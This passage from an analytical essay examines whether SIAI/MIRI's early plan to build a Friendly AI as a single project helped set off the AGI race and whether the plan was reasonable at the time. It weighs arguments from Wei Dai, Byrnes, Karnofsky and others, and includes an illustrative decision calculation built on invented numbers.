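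In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0 per cent unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He added that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name was blacked out in earlier releases, and The Tech Emails Files identifies that person as "Demis". OpenAI did raise billions, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and it released ChatGPT less than four years after Musk's email. It is hard to blame a planner in 2008 for failing to foresee nearly equal rivals when a co-founder with inside knowledge could be this wrong ten years later.

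### Did talk of Friendly AI create the rivals?

One of Wei Dai's arguments against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI is that the plan "predictably inspired" others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. His main evidence is Legg's history with Yudkowsky.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this confuses MIRI's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with its decision to tell people loudly that superhuman AI was coming and might be disastrous. MIRI could have done either without the other. Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build had sped up the race much, and said he would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group with little to contribute to building AI, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

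Byrnes thought there was a better case that the publicity had brought AGI closer. But it had also helped create the field of alignment, and he generally favoured telling people when their lives are at risk. He pointed out that Wei Dai himself had urged SIAI in 2004 to spend more on highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI. Byrnes was not involved at the time, and described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy.

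OpenAI's emails support Byrnes on the first point. Its founders were worried about Google, DeepMind and Facebook as rivals, and nobody mentions beating MIRI. The emails also support Wei Dai's broader suspicion, because fear of AGI was one of the main reasons for starting OpenAI. Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

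Byrnes's distinction also leaves out part of what SIAI did. Besides warning people about AGI, SIAI argued that someone would build it, that whoever came first would decide the future, and that a careful team should therefore try to win. A reader who accepted all of this and had a billion dollars would naturally think of starting a laboratory. A warning that nobody should build AGI would have encouraged that reader less. Introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor was also neither building an AI nor raising the alarm.

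In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is the most direct statement by a founder supporting Wei Dai's view. But Altman wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, and he may have enjoyed telling Yudkowsky, his best-known critic, that Yudkowsky had helped cause the problem.

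Not every competitor fits this explanation.

| Developer | Began | Connection with warnings about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Legg knew SIAI's work, and several investors shared its concerns |
| Google Brain | 2011 | No obvious one |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 2013 | No obvious one, and Mark Zuckerberg called such fears far-fetched |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman and Musk had read Bostrom and feared Google |

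Google and Facebook would very probably have spent heavily on neural networks after 2012 even if nobody had written about Friendly AI. It is less certain that they would have aimed for AGI as early, or put so much computing power into language models.

henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, takes the charge beyond MIRI. Researchers who worried about AGI, including Amodei, helped to develop a way of training models on human feedback and to show that larger language models improve predictably. The first method made the models useful, and the second gave companies a reason to pay for bigger ones. henryaj doubts that anyone else was eager to spend millions on training such models, but admits that all this might have happened anyway.

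He compares them with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Szilard at first urged his colleagues to keep the idea quiet, but began pressing the American government to build a bomb when he thought Germany was working on one. Germany never made a full-scale attempt, so the comparison also shows how a cautious person can start a race against a rival who is barely competing.

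### Evidence that would decide it

For DeepMind, the most useful documents would be its 2010 business plan and letters to investors. If the founders named SIAI as a competitor, or told investors that somebody else was about to build AGI, Wei Dai's claim would be much stronger. If they based their case on neuroscience and the success of learning algorithms, Byrnes would probably be right. It would also help to know why Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, but Wei Dai searched online for his reasons and found nothing.

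Legg might have taken up general AI without hearing Yudkowsky. Around the time of Yudkowsky's talk, Legg worked for Webmind, a New York company where Ben Goertzel was already trying to build a general AI. If the talk did inspire Legg, it did so by promoting AGI rather than warning about it, since Yudkowsky did not yet believe that a superhuman AI would be dangerous.

Funding is easier to trace than inspiration, and someone could find out how much of DeepMind's early funding came from people who had met its founders through SIAI, and whether other investors had turned the company down. Yudkowsky's introduction may have mattered a great deal if nobody else would invest, but it made little difference if the company had other offers.

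It is unclear whether Altman and Musk would have started OpenAI without the arguments about AI risk. Both were rich, ambitious and interested in new technology, and Google's lead might have been enough to provoke them. Letters written before Bostrom's book came out in the summer of 2014 would show whether either man was already planning to build AGI, but the released emails begin in May 2015.

Even complete archives would not show when AGI research would have taken off without the advocates who feared a race. The internal plans, from 2015 to 2019, of developers with no connection to the debate might be a better guide. If those developers were about to train large language models anyway, the advocates changed who was in the race more than when it began. If they had little interest until OpenAI's models succeeded, the advocates may have brought the race forward by several years.

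## Whether planning for one project was reasonable at the time

Whether SIAI should have planned for a single project is a separate question from whether it could have foreseen the race, because the quality of a plan doesn't depend only on how well its makers predicted the future. Wei Dai, who began arguing against the plan in 2004, thinks it was bad given what people knew then, and most of his argument would hold even if the race had never happened.

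### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai thinks the main defence of the plan is that nobody could know how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. He answers in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan was bad even if the technical problem was easy.

One of Wei Dai's arguments was that it was a mistake to solve philosophical problems against a deadline and then build the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers still thought the answers were wrong. A team building a Friendly AI needed a position on metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true) and on decision theory (how a rational agent should choose), and Yudkowsky had worked out his own views on both. When he wrote that he wouldn't flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems himself, Wei Dai asked how anyone would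 catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

One commenter suggested that academic philosophy might be so badly organised that its majority opinion is worth little, but added that other people being wrong doesn't make you right.

Wei Dai also thought that a small team would miss some of the dangers. He argued that a careful team would realise it could never be confident enough to switch the AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and that switching it on anyway would be reckless. He compared this with cryptography, where people have found false assumptions in security proofs years after publication, even though the field has had decades of public review and its problem is much simpler.

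A rough calculation shows why the number of reviewers matters. Suppose a design has ten fatal flaws and a small team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The team will find all ten only 35 per cent of the time, while a large research community with a 99 per cent chance of finding each flaw will find all ten 90 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real community might well share the team's blind spots.

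Wei Dai also argues that if the plan had worked, a small group would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world. He adds that most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to go against what most people consider ethical. He compares this to the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter that opposes building superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support.

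(He also argues that the plan encouraged competitors and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention and money.)

Wei Dai's arguments about philosophy, hidden dangers, power and consent would apply even to a team far ahead of everyone else. But they still depend partly on rivals, because a team with none could have published its designs and let thousands of people check them for decades. He says MIRI couldn't do that because it needed speed and secrecy, since it expected careless developers to build AGI if it didn't. His case therefore relies on the kind of rival the planners did expect, and doesn't require them to have foreseen OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

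### What critics wrote at the time

Wei Dai set out these arguments in 2025, when he knew how things had turned out, so his earlier writing is better evidence. In 2004 he urged SIAI to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and suggested exploring other routes to greater intelligence, such as studying human cognition and planning how to enhance it. The passage he quotes does not mention rivals.

In his next major statement, *Some thoughts on singularity strategies*, Wei Dai (2011) argued that people seemed barely clever enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if they were also clever enough to build a safe one. He thought an attempt to build Friendly AI had a low chance of success even with unlimited money. He listed the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI, and mentioned only briefly the risk of contributing to other people building one.

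In a comment under the post, apparently also written by him, he explained how this could happen. He argued that people are competitive, so an attempt to build Friendly AI would give others another motive to build AGI. Without nearly perfect security, the careful team would also leak ideas and code to developers who cared less about safety. He did not suggest how many such developers there would be, how much money they would have or how close behind they would be.

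Wei Dai came closer to the problem in a 2012 comment on Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a post introducing a series on strategy. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute wanted the first AGIs to be oracles, which only answer questions. Dai asked what good that would do if dangerous AIs followed immediately, once the knowledge of how to build oracles had spread. The same question applies to any plan that depends on who builds AGI first.

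His early objections support his claim that people could have rejected the plan on the evidence available at the time, but they are not forecasts of the race. The worry about hidden flaws dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised the objection about politics even earlier. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he complained that SIAI's theory discounted the politics that would come before superintelligence. He wanted governments to allow AI but regulate it, and found it hard to imagine anyone creating a safe superintelligence in secret.

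### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The most thorough criticism of the period came from GiveWell, whose supporters had repeatedly asked it to assess SIAI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

He imagined that SIAI had designed what it believed was a Friendly AI, with an apparently airtight argument for its safety, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check that argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if SIAI switched the AI on. Complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results, and this plan would risk the whole world on an untested theory.

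Karnofsky also thought SIAI was preparing for the wrong kind of machine. He called a program like Google Maps a tool, because it calculates and displays a good route but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best plan it found. He expected AGI to be a tool by default because nearly all software was. He thought people could then use it to work out how to make an agent safe, and SIAI's earlier theories would be unnecessary.

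Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to gain power quickly and beat other teams. He replied that a programmer in such a hurry would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness. He thought it would be more useful to find security measures that stopped people from launching dangerous agents. This objection applies to both versions of MIRI's mission. If MIRI built the AI itself, it would have to finish before the hurried programmer, and if it only supplied the theory, the programmer wouldn't use it.

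Karnofsky raised competition only to answer an objection to tools, not as a reason to expect SIAI to lose. AI companies in 2026 are building agents as well as tools, partly because customers will pay for software that does the work for them, so his critics were closer to the truth on that point.

Karnofsky also doubted that SIAI could carry out its plan to develop both AI and a theory of Friendliness before anyone else developed AI. He saw no achievements suggesting it was suited to this, and its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who ran SIAI, read a draft and accepted that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, particularly about SIAI's past competence, or ones it had not answered clearly in writing.

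Supporters commonly argued that even a tiny chance of success justified funding SIAI, because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied mainly on this argument. He rejected it, and noted in 2012 that the most prominent people at SIAI rejected it too. They thought donors should support the institute only if its chances were reasonably good, which made its record and abilities relevant.

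### A bad plan compared with what?

Steven Byrnes replied to Wei Dai that critics of the plan have to compare it with the alternatives, not just list its faults. He had understood the argument for Friendly AI to be that it was a very bad plan but every other plan was even worse.

Byrnes also thought that most of the faults Wei Dai listed were unavoidable. In his view, superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, so somebody will eventually build it. Even a large international project would probably use untested philosophy, overlook dangers and leave a few people in a position to seize power. If it paused to win the world's consent, someone else would finish first. He expected such a project to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse.

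This is a good reply to a critic who offers no alternative, but it depends on superintelligence needing little computing power. If it needs a lot, governments and chip makers can slow its development, and the faults are easier to avoid.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, offered another defence. He argued that a team could work on alignment without being overconfident and build the AI only if that work succeeded. Many of MIRI's researchers did move on to other things when alignment proved too hard.

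The plan's first steps were fairly harmless, and would have produced some theory even if the project had stopped after them. In the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wanted to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. One of his colleagues was working on the mathematics of probability and logic.

Wei Dai doubted that MIRI's team would have stopped if it had come close to success, because a small group in a hurry might have convinced itself that its design was safe. He thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, and believed that MIRI would otherwise have had a high chance of destroying the world. MIRI never had an AI to switch on, so its record does not show what it would have done with one.

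Benson-Tilsen thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Wei Dai said he would have been more forgiving if MIRI had said this while it was pursuing its plan, but he couldn't recall it doing so. Even then, he wouldn't have endorsed the rule, because people tend to think they are careful and others are reckless. The two agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident, but disagreed about how much, and about how safe an AI had to be before a desperate team could launch it.

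The second disagreement depends on comparing two probabilities. Launching an AI improves humanity's chances only if a good outcome is more likely with the launch than without it. If Karnofsky was right that even a carefully checked design had less than a 10 per cent chance of turning out well, launching one made sense only if the chance of a good outcome without it was even lower.

The planners thought doom might be likely enough to justify a launch, but others who took the danger seriously were more hopeful. The Future of Humanity Institute researcher recalled that colleagues had estimated the chance of AI this century, of an intelligence explosion given AI, and of doom given an explosion. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Even an 80 per cent chance of doom after an explosion leaves a 20 per cent chance of survival, which is twice Karnofsky's upper limit for survival with the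 Friendly AI. By these estimates, launching it would have lowered the chance of survival.

Oliver Habryka defended the planners on different grounds. He thought they had been open about their doubts, had also supported other approaches, and had said they would change course if they were wrong. Yudkowsky's admission in 2008 that human enhancement might prove easier or safer is good evidence for this. But Yudkowsky was unsure mainly about which technology to work on. He seems to have been much surer of his philosophy, and Wei Dai thought overconfidence there would do the most damage.

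### The alternatives people proposed

The plan's critics suggested several alternatives. Wei Dai preferred to make people more intelligent first, by cloning exceptional scientists or selecting embryos, and then have those people work on Friendly AI. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge had already described enhancing human intelligence as a route to superintelligence. In 2011 Justin Shovelain showed about two dozen people a document arguing that enhancement should come before AI, and told Wei Dai that most of them agreed or nearly agreed. They were presumably people he knew rather than a representative sample, but the single-project strategy was clearly not the only one with support in those circles.

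In 2008, Yudkowsky had given his reasons for putting AI ahead of human enhancement. He compared enhancing the brain to inflating a bird until it is the size of a 747, which might be harder than building the aeroplane from scratch. If enhancement was likewise harder than AI, he argued, waiting for enhanced people could be fatal. If AI was much harder than enhancement, working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm. Wei Dai answered that this work would do harm if dangerous AI and enhancement were about equally hard and Friendly AI was much harder, because it would take people and money away from enhancement.

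Byrnes doubted that more geniuses would help, since existing ones had done more for dangerous AI than for safe AI, and extra ones might simply bring both closer. Wei Dai had argued in 2011 that smarter people would see the danger more clearly and be less tempted to skip precautions.

Timing was a more serious problem. Even if embryo selection for intelligence had worked immediately, a child born in 2012 would be only 14 in 2026. Wei Dai recognised this and proposed trying to delay all significant AI projects until the new researchers had grown up. His alternative therefore needed a pause of several decades, which would be harder to arrange if many developers were competing.

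Few people thought a long delay was realistic. The Future of Humanity Institute researcher expected attempts to stop dangerous AI to fail, but thought that offering companies practical help with safety could work. The researcher also suggested weakening an arms race by having AI companies own shares in one another, having investment funds require companies to disclose their AI work, and rewarding developers for publishing interim results. These measures suit a race between companies well, although competition authorities might have objected to the shared ownership. Studying them in 2012 would have taken few resources.

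Public warnings were the easiest alternative to start, since SIAI was already giving them. The question was whether it should have made them its main work, as MIRI did after 2023. Warnings might have attracted more developers, but they could also have built support for regulation, which some people within MIRI thought promising by 2013. Wei Dai noted in a 2011 comment that it is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one. An institute that did both would have had trouble explaining why its own project should be an exception.

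The remaining way to avoid a race was for groups to agree to unite behind one project. The researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute would have given military development priority over commercial and academic work if possible, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended in 2013 that groups merge. A joint project could have had more reviewers and a better claim to public consent than a small team working in secret. But it would still have concentrated power, and it needed the kind of large-scale cooperation that Yudkowsky expected to take decades.

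Donors could also have waited. Karnofsky advised people who cared mainly about human extinction to put their money into a fund and announce that they would later give it to organisations working on such risks. Waiting would have kept the money available until it was clearer who was building AGI, but it would also have left much early research undone.

### An example with invented numbers

How likely did a race have to be before SIAI should have chosen something other than a single-project plan? Suppose it could have put its effort into either that plan or a coordination plan of warnings, policy work and agreements between developers. A plan succeeds if it produces a good outcome that would not have happened otherwise. All the figures below are invented.

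| Plan | Chance of success without close rivals | Chance of success with close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Single project | 5% | 0.5% |
| Coordination | 3% | 2% |

Close rivals hurt both plans, but they hurt the single project much more. Let p be the probability of close rivals. In percentage points, the single-project plan's overall chance of success is

5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 5 − 4.5p,

and the coordination plan's is

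3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p.

The single project is better if 5 − 4.5p is greater than 3 − p, which is true when p is below 2/3.5, or about 57 per cent.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If the single project succeeds with probability a without close rivals and b with them, and coordination succeeds with probability c without them and d with them, the threshold is

p = (a − c) / [(a − c) + (d − b)],

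provided that a is greater than c and d is greater than b. The threshold is high if the single project has a large advantage when it has no close rivals, and low if coordination has a large advantage when there are some.

| Change to the example | Single project is better if p is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 57% |
| Single project succeeds 10% of the time without close rivals | 82% |
| Single project succeeds 4% of the time without close rivals | 40% |
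| Coordination succeeds only 1% of the time with close rivals | 80% |
| Coordination succeeds 3% of the time even with close rivals | 44% |
| Single project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would not otherwise have happened | 29% |
| The same, with a 2% chance | 0% |

The last two rows subtract the chance of causing a disaster from the single project's chance of success in both cases. A 2 per cent chance of disaster is enough to remove its whole advantage, so the single project would be the worse choice if there were any chance of close rivals. Wei Dai and Karnofsky could therefore reject the plan without predicting a race, because they thought it had a substantial chance of doing harm, and at that level of risk the likelihood of rivals hardly matters.

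Someone who disagreed with them about harm would have faced a close decision. If p is 50 per cent, the single project succeeds 2.75 per cent of the time and coordination 2.5 per cent. If p is 60 per cent, coordination is slightly better, at 2.4 per cent against 2.3 per cent. Hindsight raises such estimates by about ten points on average, which would be enough to make a sensible choice from 2008 look like a mistake.

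The example also shows how useful it could be to investigate rivals before choosing a plan. If p is 50 per cent and SIAI could find out in advance whether it would have close rivals, it could choose the single project if there were none and coordination if there were some. Its chance of success would be half of 5 per cent plus half of 2 per cent, or 3.5 per cent. That is 0.75 percentage points higher than if it chose the single project without knowing, a gain three times as large as the difference between the two plans. No study could have given SIAI certainty, but even a rough answer would have been useful.

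A real institute could also have divided its effort. If the first few people working on coordination would achieve more than the next few, a planner who was unsure about rivals should have put some people on each plan. But secrecy is hard to combine with public campaigning, so pursuing both plans might have worked less well than pursuing either one alone.

### What "naïve" could mean

People who call the early planners naïve may mean several things, some much better supported by the evidence than others. The planners did think about competition. SIAI expected other people to build AGI, and by 2012 Muehlhauser was asking how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could go slowly.

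But none of the questions in his post is about how a small team could stay ahead of much richer ones, or what it should do if it couldn't. Hanson had argued publicly in 2008 that the leader might be only about a year ahead, and the planners could easily have spent a few months studying that possibility. It is fair to call them naïve for not studying it more, even if they would have kept the same plan afterwards.

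There is also good evidence that they were naïve about themselves. A small institute with few technical achievements and weak financial controls hoped to answer questions that philosophers had failed to settle for centuries, and then to act on its answers with little outside review. Critics objected at the time, and their objections did not depend on knowing about OpenAI or how much chips would matter.

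It is harder to show that the single-project strategy was naïve in the sense that no sensible person would have chosen it. In 2008 many people who worked on AGI thought building it depended on a few ideas, and most forecasters did not expect rivals to stay close to the leader. Someone who shared those views, thought the world was probably doomed without the plan, and trusted the team not to launch a bad design could reasonably have supported it.

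Planning for one project became harder to justify as the evidence changed, even for a planner who always put the chance of close rivals at 50 per cent. In the invented example, the single project is that planner's better choice in 2008, when its chance of success without close rivals is 5 per cent. By 2016 it was clear that a small team would struggle to match the salaries and computers of the large companies. If that lowered the 5 per cent to 4, the threshold above which the single project is the worse choice would fall to 40 per cent, and the planner should have changed plans.
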